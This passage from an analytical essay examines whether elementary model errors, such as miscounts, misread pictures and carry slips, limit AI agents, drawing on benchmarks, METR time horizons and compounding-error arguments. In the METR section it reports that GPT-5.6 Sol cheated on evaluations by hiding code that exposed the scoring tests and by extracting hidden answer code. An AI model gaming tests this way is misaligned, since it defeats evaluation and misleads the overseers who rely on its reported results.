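Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that models get wrong, so these scores are not failure rates in ordinary use. In May and June 2026 they put each candidate seed to five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small, fast Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model answered four times. They kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. The seed also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to be surprising.

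The filter makes models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions, but it's hard to say by how much. A question needs only one wrong answer in 20 to pass the filter. If each of the five models had a 97% chance of getting a question right each time, the question would still pass 46% of the time. The exam therefore probably includes both questions that some models reliably get wrong and questions that one model happened to miss.

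Selection could also account for some of the gain if a newer model scores higher than the five that screened the seeds. At least one of those five had answered each seed wrong, but nobody had chosen the seeds to be hard for newer models. New questions, chosen without looking at any model's answers, would measure the improvement more fairly.

Ordinary use can be harder than an exam because people put easy questions inside long documents and add irrelevant instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly, but failed it when the prompt was longer.

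### The human baseline

Faisal reports that a seed stayed in the final set only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly, so a model that misses a seed in this set has made an elementary failure as defined here. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers the same seeds and the same four raters, about 37% of the seeds had one wrong answer and the rest had none.

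On single attempts, the best models were therefore more accurate than the raters, who probably answered less carefully than they would have with their own money at stake. Removing the seeds that two or more raters missed also raised the human average, and the other filter lowered the models' scores.

Nobody seems to have reported how often one person gets all 16 answers in a family right. If the raters' mistakes were independent, the figure would be about 21%, but that is surely too low, because someone who understands a question about a neon sign will usually understand its three variations too. The exam shows that models are inconsistent, but without human scores on whole families, we can't tell whether they are less consistent than people.

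### Pictures and text

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. The largest groups, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), are misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

The exam has more picture questions than text questions, 316 against 228, but that explains only part of the imbalance in errors. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers and can occur only on picture questions, so at most 27% of the wrong answers came from text questions, which are 42% of the exam. The error rate on picture questions was therefore at least about twice the rate on text questions. If the same split holds for Astra, it got at most about 1.4% of the text questions wrong. This estimate is rough because the 73% covers all the models, and the weaker ones made most of the errors.

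Letting the models reason more before answering helped much more on text and symbolic tasks than on pictures, probably because a chain of thought can only use what the network has already extracted from the picture. If the network gets a letter's colour wrong, the model can reason carefully about the order of the words and still give the wrong list. An agent that adds up receipts from photographs would face these errors when reading the amounts, before it did any arithmetic.

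Very little of the exam tests arithmetic. The category for basic calculation, which covers whole numbers, money and simple addition, has three families, or 12 of the 544 questions. A model answers each question six times, for a total of 72 answers. Even if all 72 were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 4%. The other text categories are larger but still small. The category for applying rules to symbols regardless of their meaning has eight families, and the one for following restrictions that go against a model's usual way of writing has 13.

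There may be few sums because the researchers dropped questions that their five models always got right. By mid-2026, that may have included most of the simple sums they could think of. But the sums that a few researchers think of are a poor guide to which ones a model gets wrong, and testing every sum is more thorough.

### The first mistake

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, did this in January 2026. Sato, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, tests a model on every problem of size 1, then every problem of size 2, and so on until it makes a mistake. Let $T_n$ be the set of all problems up to size $n$, and let $C$ be the set that the model answers correctly. The *zero-error horizon* is

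$$\max\{\, n \mid T_n \subseteq C \,\},$$

the largest size up to which the model makes no mistakes at all. Sato fixes the prompt and has the model always take its most probable token, so that chance plays no part. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in a version from December 2025, the results were as follows:

| Task | Zero-error horizon | A problem it missed at the next size | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
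|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two numbers | Both up to 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity of the number of 1s | 4 digits | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Checking whether brackets are balanced | 10 brackets | A string of 11 brackets | No | Yes |
| Fewest colours for a network, with linked points in different colours | 4 points | Five points joined by four links | 2 | 3 |

The bracket error is especially surprising because every opening bracket needs a closing one, so a string with an odd number of brackets can't be balanced. The string was a run of opening brackets followed by a run of closing ones, so it looked very much like a balanced string. It probably splits into tokens of several brackets each, which would hide the exact number and make the error similar to the strawberry problem.

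The multiplication error looks more like a slip a person would make. To work out 127 × 82 on paper, one adds 127 × 80 = 10,160 and 127 × 2 = 254. The tens column adds to 6 + 5 = 11, so a 1 carries into the hundreds. Forgetting that 1 gives exactly 10,314, the model's answer. GPT-5.2 may not have multiplied this way internally, since a network can reach the same wrong number by another route.

A horizon of 126 is rather impressive for multiplication. GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right when the prompt told it to answer with only the integer. In early 2023, GPT-4 got two in five three-digit multiplications wrong. The parity result is much less impressive, since there are only 30 binary strings of up to four digits.

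The horizon doesn't show how common errors are beyond it. There are 32 strings of five 0s and 1s, and a model that misses one of them has the same horizon as a model that misses half. A single mistake on a small problem can also lower the horizon a lot. Sato regards this sensitivity as an advantage in safety-critical work, where it makes the horizon a better warning than an average, but it also makes the horizon a poor summary of how good a model is.

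The horizon also depends on the wording of the prompt. Sato tried five prompts on the Qwen 2.5 models, a family of open models from 2024, and the horizon of the 14-billion-parameter version ranged from 26 to 43. GPT-5.2's horizon of 126 was measured with only one prompt, and the model might fail on smaller numbers with another.

### Accuracy without a safe range

The same family shows that accuracy doesn't determine the horizon. Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B both got 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but the 32B model's first error came at 34 and the 72B model's at 43. The smallest version, with half a billion parameters, got 55% right but had a horizon of zero, because it answered that 1 × 1 is 2.

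Sato argues that the larger models have moved from memorizing products to applying the rules of multiplication. The smallest model was more likely to be right on products that occur often in a large sample of web text (a correlation of 0.27), but this link had almost disappeared in the largest model (0.04), which is reasonable evidence against memorization. Sato also found that the share of errors that were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rose from 58% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest, and takes this as indirect evidence of something like long multiplication.

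The second finding has another explanation. The networks that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied add by working out the last digit separately from the rough size of the answer. A network that multiplied in a similar way would also tend to get the last digit right and miss by a multiple of ten, without multiplying column by column.

### Does more reasoning remove these errors?

Sato's main test allowed no tools and asked for only the answer, so it resembles the immediate answers discussed in the first section. A person asked to say 127 × 82 without a pause would probably get it wrong too. The parity of 11000 is easier, because most adults can see at a glance that it contains two 1s.

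On 22 January 2026, Sato also gave the eleven-character bracket string to GPT-5.2-Thinking, a leading reasoning model, through the ChatGPT website. Working in written steps should make all of these problems easy, but Sato reports that the model frequently still wrongly called the string balanced after many phrasings were tried. Sato gives no count of attempts, so we can't calculate a failure rate, and the website doesn't give the same answer every time.

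A calculator would remove the multiplication errors if the model used it, and Sato accepts that a model with one might have no limit on that task.

Sato didn't measure how much reasoning reduces these errors. Kelly and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and found that it helps more with text than with pictures, but this doesn't show that it eliminates errors on easy text questions.

### The state of elementary failures in late 2026

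Some failures are now rare. Leading models spell out "strawberry" and count its r's correctly, though developers may have trained them on that question. They also multiply two-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Adding a truly irrelevant detail to a school word problem no longer measurably lowers their accuracy, at least for the models researchers have retested.

The best models still misread pictures, which is their most common elementary failure on Google DeepMind's exam. Models also often fail to combine two facts when they have to answer immediately. They probably get long sums wrong too, but the large study of them included no models released after 2025. Developers can avoid many of these errors by letting the model reason or run code, but errors in reading pictures are harder to avoid.

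Reasoning models still sometimes get a small number of easy text questions wrong for no visible reason. These failures are rare, but a user can't predict them. For example, 127 × 82 looks no harder than the 15,876 products that GPT-5.2 got right, and a model that passes one version of a question may fail a close variation.

Developers are slow to find such errors by testing. If a model fails a kind of question once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 700 attempts to have an even chance of seeing a failure. An agent that handles such questions all day will make the error before the developer sees it, quite possibly in the middle of a task.

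## Arguments that elementary failures limit agents

An agent that gets one easy step wrong may spoil the whole task, and a long task has many steps. This is the simplest reason to think elementary failures will keep agents from completing long tasks on their own. Yann LeCun made the best-known version of this argument in 2023.

### Compounding errors

1. Each step goes wrong with the same probability $e$, independently of the other steps.
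2. A task succeeds only if every step is right.
3. So an agent completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer.

This formula gives the halfway points stated earlier, with half the runs having failed by step 69 at 99% accuracy per step and by step 693 at 99.9%. LeCun's steps were single tokens, and his $e$ was the chance that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. He accepted that training can reduce $e$, but this only postpones the failure. On a lecture slide, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

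Engineers have applied the same reasoning to agents. Utkarsh Kanwat, who has worked on more than a dozen such systems for companies, argues that companies need reliability above 99.9%, which soon rules out long autonomous workflows (Jacobs, *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*). For a 20-step task to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 20,000 attempts.

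The argument is valid, but it rests on three assumptions that Miranda (2026) identifies in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and errors are never repaired. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The argument also depends on what counts as an error. A question usually has many acceptable answers, and one objection in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* is that text can drift away from what a model saw in training and still be coherent and true.

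The assumption that errors are never repaired is the weakest of the three. Even at one error per million tokens, the agents that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have made about 6,000 errors, so the formula gives them practically no chance of success. They succeeded because Lean rejected the false steps.

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but immediately catches and fixes nine out of ten of these errors. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave a lasting error, so it does as well as an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right and never checks. If it catches a share $c$ of its errors, it completes $n$ steps with probability

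$$\bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

If the agent caught 99 of every 100 errors, its chance of success would not fall to half until about 6,900 steps. But that chance would still eventually fall to zero, because the agent never corrects an error it misses at first.

An agent that can also find old errors does better. Miranda suggests modelling it as either on track or off track. At each step it goes off track with probability $e$, and if it is already off track, it gets back with probability $r$. Over a long task, the chance of being on track settles at

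$$\frac{r}{e+r}.$$

With $e = 1\%$ and $r = 10\%$, this is about 91% after both 100 and 100,000 steps. Miranda proposes testing which formula better describes a language model paired with a program that checks its work, but reports no results.

Some errors can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file or paying the wrong supplier and never getting the money back. If about 1% of steps contain an error and one error in ten is irreparable, about 0.1% of steps do permanent damage, and half of the runs fail within roughly 700 steps however well the agent repairs its other errors. LeCun's formula is therefore a reasonable guide to irreversible actions. However, an agent takes far fewer irreversible actions than it generates tokens, and its harness can hold those actions until a person approves them.

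The formula also underestimates success when errors cluster, as they did on Humanity's First Exam, and the gap grows with the length of the task. An agent that gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half averages 99%. It completes 62% of tasks with 69 steps, where the formula predicts 50%, and half of those with 693 steps, where the formula predicts 0.1%. But when it fails a difficult task, a second attempt is likely to fail too. The formula overestimates success when errors become more frequent as a task goes on, which Sinha and colleagues found can happen when a model's earlier mistakes are in its context.

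### Does an agent have a half-life?

In 2025, a version of LeCun's formula turned out to describe real agents fairly well. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had given agents 170 tasks, many of them in software engineering, and compared their success with how long skilled people needed. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is how long a task takes skilled people when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it.

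Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant *hazard rate*, which means the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. An agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ then completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

so $h$ is its half-life, as with a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

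The model predicts an agent's horizon at any success rate from its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, for example, should be 0.32 times as long. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Horizons were doubling every seven months at the time, so adding a nine at the same task length would take about two more years.

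Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that these tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. This might be because people correct their errors, or because METR pooled people of different skill and the best of them kept succeeding on tasks that were too long for the others.

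Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if $\kappa = 1$ and falls during the task if $\kappa < 1$. Hamilton found that $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the hazard probably isn't constant.

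For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means more failures on short tasks than a constant hazard does, even though an agent that survives the beginning becomes less likely to fail later. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute, compared with nearly nine minutes under a constant hazard. Both figures come from models rather than measurements. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, yet it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

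Even the falling hazard may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. If each task has its own constant hazard, then as tasks get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all the hard ones. The remaining successes come from the easy ones, so the overall success rate falls more slowly. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a curve like METR's can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task. When Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty with constant hazards, Hamilton's method gave a $\kappa$ of 0.53.

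Running the same task twice provides better evidence. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. The two-hour task is easier if the hazard falls during a task, because its second hour is then safer than starting again, and harder if the hazard rises. This comparison works even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length and the runs are independent.

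No model's results clearly indicated a falling hazard in any of Zhao's main analyses. In the older of METR's two data sets, all five leading models' results indicated a rising one. In the newer set, nine of the ten leading models also showed a rising hazard when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. A rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or just that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to do them. Zhao concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths could distinguish these explanations.

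The repeated runs also undermine the idea that agents fail mainly through random slips. Zhao cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. So when an agent completes half of the tasks of a certain length, it nearly always completes many of them and nearly always fails many others. This pattern seems to fit missing abilities better than LeCun's formula, although the other 17% of the sets contained both outcomes.

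### A proof about computation

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) claims to prove that there is a limit to what agents can do, whatever their error rate. The paper received little attention until Wired featured it months later. Landymore notes in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* that the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

1. To process a text of $N$ tokens, a model performs about $N^2 d$ calculations, where $d$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The difficulty of the question makes no difference.
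2. Some tasks need more calculation than that.
3. So a model, or an agent built on one, can't carry out those tasks correctly.

To support the first premise, Sikka and Sikka measured a small Llama model, which performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt was a question about renewable energy or a puzzle about a squared number. The second premise comes from the *time hierarchy theorem* of 1965, which proves that computers can solve some problems only if they have more time. Sikka and Sikka combine the two premises in their own theorem, which states that if a prompt of $N$ tokens contains a task whose difficulty grows like $n^3$ or faster, where $n$ is smaller than $N$, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". As a corollary, they argue that agents can't in general check each other's work on such a task, because checking it often takes as much calculation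 as doing it.

The first premise holds for one forward pass, but Sikka and Sikka compare the computation available in that single pass with the computation a whole task requires. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, so the model can do about 1,000 times as much computation. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes out enough steps can in principle solve any problem that takes polynomial time, including tasks whose running time grows like $n^3$ or $n^4$.

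Their example of matrix multiplication also has a problem. Multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) with $n$ rows and columns takes about $n^3$ multiplications by the usual method. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, so its length $N$ is at least $2n^2$ tokens, and $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$. For $n = 100$, the task takes a million multiplications, while the model can do over 400 million calculations for the first token of its answer alone. A language model may well get such a product wrong, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

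Another example is listing every string of $k$ tokens from a set of $n$. There are $n^k$ such strings, so a complete list soon becomes impossibly long. Sikka and Sikka then claim that a model also can't say how many strings there are. But the amount of work depends on the method as well as the question, and counting the strings only requires calculating $n^k$, not listing them. With two tokens and strings of length 20, the answer is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576.

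They have an answer of sorts, which is to also count it as a hallucination when a model happens to give the right answer without carrying out the task as stated. This definition makes the theorem easier to defend but much less informative to a user, since some of the "hallucinations" are correct answers.

Sikka and Sikka's case against agents checking each other relies on the travelling salesperson problem, where the claim to be checked is that a route through a number of cities is the shortest. Twenty cities have about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible routes. A person who compared one per second would need almost two billion years, so people have the same limit, as does any computer that compares every route. Sikka and Sikka explicitly rule out shortcuts, but a standard method that reuses the best partial routes needs only about 400 million steps, and an agent could run it as a program. A firm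 that just wants a route under 900 kilometres can check a proposal by adding up 20 distances.

Using a program also removes the first premise, because the calculation no longer happens inside the model. Sikka and Sikka concede much of this. They mention composite systems and combinations of language models with more rigorous tools as ways around the limits, and they write that their result concerns individual models and that several working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". An agent calls its model many times in a loop and can write its results to files between calls. If two models together can exceed the theorem's limits, it seems that one model running a thousand times can too.

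On reasoning models, they say only that they intuitively don't expect the extra tokens to help and will analyse the question later. One of their reasons is that each token still comes from the same limited operation, and a single step of a task may require more than that operation can do. But for problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, hard steps can be divided into easier ones. Their other reason is that a model's token budget is far too small for many complex tasks, which is a real practical limit. They cite Apple's Tower of Hanoi results in support. Five months after that study, however, Meyerson and colleagues' system made 1,048,575 correct moves by spreading them over millions of short calls.

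No scholarly reply to *Hallucination Stations* seems to have appeared. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a related argument more carefully, proving that every language model, however large, must answer some questions wrongly. The proof lists all possible models, assigns questions to each and defines the right answer as the opposite of that model's output. But the argument applies to any learning system that a computer could run, and it doesn't show that the errors would occur in invoices or anywhere else that people would care about.

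### Errors as a symptom

A wrong sum may do no harm and still reveal something about how a model works. Several critics rely on this, and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A system that had learned a general procedure for addition would apply it to any two numbers.
2. Language models add some numbers correctly and get similar ones wrong, so they have learned something narrower.
3. Their other skills come from the same kind of training, so those skills probably have gaps too, in places that nobody can predict.
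4. An autonomous agent will meet situations that nobody has tested, so nobody can safely leave it to work alone.

Bie and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument that elementary failures limit agents. Some of their models did better on certain longer numbers than on shorter ones, which is unexpected in a system that adds column by column. They infer that today's models have considerable weaknesses that no one can fully anticipate, and doubt that fixing these one at a time will ever produce a reliable general-purpose system. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Communications of the ACM that this kind of intelligence "works when it works", and that even models trained to reason can't guarantee correct answers. Gary Marcus, in *AI agents hype versus reality redux*, argues that building agents requires common sense and sound reasoning, and that building reliable ones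 requires solving hallucination first.

Researchers propose different remedies for these failures. Bie and colleagues say models need new designs, data and training to do arithmetic without tools. Peiyang Song, who worked on the survey of reasoning failures, said in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* that scaling alone is unlikely to remove all such failures and that human-level reasoning may require changes to the architecture. Kambhampati would keep the language model and add an outside checker. His example is Google's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean and tries again whenever Lean rejects one. If this works, a model that fails unpredictably can still be part of a dependable system.

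One objection to the second premise comes from linguistics. Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker produces on a given occasion with limited time, memory and attention. Someone who slips while adding a long column of figures still knows how to add. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied this distinction to comparisons of people and machines. A model's wrong total may likewise come from the conditions of the test rather than an inability to add.

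One could excuse any failure this way, so the distinction is useful only if evidence can separate the two. A sensible test is to change the conditions without giving the model any part of the method. If the errors mostly disappear, the model already had the competence. Putting commas in the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on addition from 76% to 98%, so it passes this test. Close carry errors also look more like slips than like a wrong rule, since most models make them at a roughly steady rate. The reversal curse looks like a real gap in competence, because the fine-tuned models gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

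However, a firm that uses an agent is affected by how the agent performs, and won't care much whether it had the competence to do better. The distinction between competence and performance mainly helps a developer choose a remedy. If the model has the competence, better prompts, written steps or a different harness may be enough. Otherwise, it needs more training or a tool.

The third premise has a different weakness. People learn to add before they learn algebra, and they use addition to do algebra, so a person who can't add almost certainly can't do algebra. Bie and colleagues themselves point out that language models don't follow this order. They can do better than experts on advanced problems and worse than small children on sums. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* adds that such unhumanlike failures have persisted as the systems have improved. We therefore can't conclude from a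 wrong sum that a model can't reorganize a database, although we could reasonably conclude something similar about a person.

But we also can't conclude that a model can book a trip because it has proved a famous conjecture. An employer can predict a job candidate's work from a few exam results because people tend to find tasks difficult in a familiar order. Without that order, we can't infer how a model will do on easy tasks from how it does on hard ones, or the reverse. So this objection defeats the claim that a model which fails at easy tasks must fail at harder ones, but it doesn't refute the claim that models are unpredictable and, if anything, strengthens it.

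One can estimate how often an agent fails without predicting each failure. If an agent handles 300 randomly chosen invoices without an error, its error rate on such invoices is very probably below 1%, and after 3,000 without an error, below 0.1%. These estimates hold only while the model and the kind of invoices stay the same. The argument from symptoms is therefore weak against an agent with a narrow routine, which its owner can test on real examples. It is much stronger against an autonomous agent as defined here, because no sample of past work represents everything the agent will meet in long and varied tasks.

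### When an elementary failure is informative

An elementary failure is good evidence about an agent if three conditions hold. The agent's work has to depend on the mechanism that failed. No tool can have taken over that part of the work. And the error has to go unnoticed until it does damage. Here is how four failures compare for the agent from the first section that prepares a month's expenses:

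| Failure | Does the work depend on it? | Can a tool take over? | Would anything reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting the r's in a word | Hardly ever | Yes, with one line of code | It rarely matters |
| Adding a long list of amounts wrongly | Yes, every month | Yes, if the agent uses it | A comparison with the bank statement |
| Reading 38 as 33 on a photographed receipt | Yes, for every receipt | Partly, as text-recognition software also misreads | The same comparison, if the payment is on the statement |
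| Claiming a private purchase that is on the same receipt | Yes, sometimes | No | Probably nothing, because the amounts match |

Most of the famous failures are in the upper rows. The last row resembles the car wash question, because the request for the month's expenses leaves the relevant requirement unstated. A model that misses such requirements in a puzzle may well miss them in real tasks, where no program can supply them and the result looks normal.

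Researchers can also satisfy the first condition by testing agents on the work they would do. Marcus's *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* mentions a test in which Penrose.com used a year of actual data from payment companies to check how well AI systems keep track of account balances. An error on that test is much better evidence about a bookkeeping agent than any number of errors in counting letters.

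The conditions are matters of degree, and their effects multiply. Suppose an agent does some operation 100 times a day and the model gets it wrong 1% of the time, which makes one error a day. If a tool handles 95% of the cases, there is one error every 20 days, and if a check catches nine in ten of the rest, one gets through every 200 days. This assumes the check fails for different reasons than the model does. If the same model does the checking and misunderstands the task in the same way, it will approve its own mistake, and the agent is back to one error every 20 days.

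## What tests of agents show

Agents improved greatly in 2025 and 2026, but elementary failures persisted, sometimes in the same model. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, failed both the car wash question and Sato's string of eleven brackets. At the time, it also held the record for the longest software tasks an agent could complete, which would take a programmer about six hours. As an agent, it could take many steps and use tools, whereas Sato's main test allowed only an immediate answer. Still, anyone who judged GPT-5.2 by the brackets would have badly underestimated its programming ability.

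### How METR measures a time horizon

The six-hour figure is a 50% time horizon, the measure that Ord and Hamilton tried to model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases it on over a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task, then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time people need. Such a curve has the form

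$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance requires $(t/h)^\beta = 1/4$, so the 80% horizon is $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, $\beta$ is almost exactly 1. An agent with the same $\beta$ and a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of ten hours and a 90% horizon of about four and a half. It would fail half of its 40-hour tasks, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean anyone could leave it unsupervised for a week.

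The table below gives METR's estimates for leading models. Most appear in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The figures for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol are from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays it from The Information.

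| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours |
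| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks in January and again in November 2026, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The January change made little difference. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 older models, the new values generally fell within the old ranges of uncertainty. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months with the November tasks, roughly half of METR's first estimate. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

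### Too few hard tasks

The range for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes to estimate a horizon, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The problem was worse for Mythos Preview, because only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more.

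METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one counts the cheating attempts, and METR considers no value in that range reliable.

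Cheating is nearly the opposite of an elementary failure, because the model worked out how the test operated, which few untrained adults could have done. It then solved a problem nobody had asked it to solve. Cheating is arguably worse than a wrong sum for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because checking the result may not reveal it.

METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes ordinary work hard. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize mistakes. LeCun's compounding formula applies best when mistakes are irreversible, so a long horizon on these tasks is weak evidence against his argument as it applies to jobs such as paying invoices. Witkin also objects that METR took its human completion times from a very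 small group of its own peers.

METR has acknowledged some of these problems. In September 2026, it based its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on five long or judgment-heavy tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of rating conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). On 20 November, it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

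The update includes much longer tasks, which eases the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human completion times for these tasks as estimates, so the horizons of the strongest models now seem to depend partly on guesses about how long people would take.

The update also includes tasks without a checkable answer. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him. One would expect such results from reinforcement learning, since there is no quick way to check whether a research idea was worthwhile.

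### A hundred everyday tasks

Even short, everyday tasks can be hard to specify. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on personal errands in *ShellBench*. They grouped more than ten million real requests to AI assistants by similarity, and developers then built 100 tasks around common types. Each task combines a request, typically about 43 words long, with a folder of emails, calendar entries, receipts, chat logs and saved web pages. The typical folder holds 188 files, and some contain outdated records or phishing emails.

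For 90 of the tasks, a language model marks the result against a checklist of 5 to 13 items. Some items check whether the work is correct, and others check safety, such as whether the agent kept private information out of a reply. The agent passes only if it satisfies every item. Programs mark the other ten tasks.

Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses, with three levels of reasoning effort and three attempts at each task. They left out one combination of model and harness, so the total was 53,100 attempts. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the harnesses.

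| Model | Passed, single attempt | Passed all three attempts | Failed a safety check | Passed, without source and outdated-record checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% | 74.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% | 64.1% |
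| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% | 38.4% |

GPT-6 Astra completes about half of the METR software tasks that take a person a week, but it failed more than a third of these errands, even though a typical attempt took an agent only one to three minutes. The time a task takes a person evidently doesn't measure its difficulty for agents across different kinds of tasks.

Strict marking explains part of the gap. One task asks for a restaurant where four friends can have dinner after work. One can't eat shellfish, another can't have sesame oil, and a third has to be back online by 8:45. A saved web page lists one candidate as open, but an email shows that someone has booked the whole place for the evening. The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. In 331 of the failures, the only fault was that the agent hadn't named the files behind its decision.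 The user had asked for those files, so the omission is a real fault, but it is much less serious than choosing a closed restaurant.

The last column of the table excludes the items about naming sources and handling outdated records. Astra's pass rate rises by 12 percentage points, so about a third of its failures came from those items alone. Koc and colleagues don't say what kinds of mistake made up the rest.

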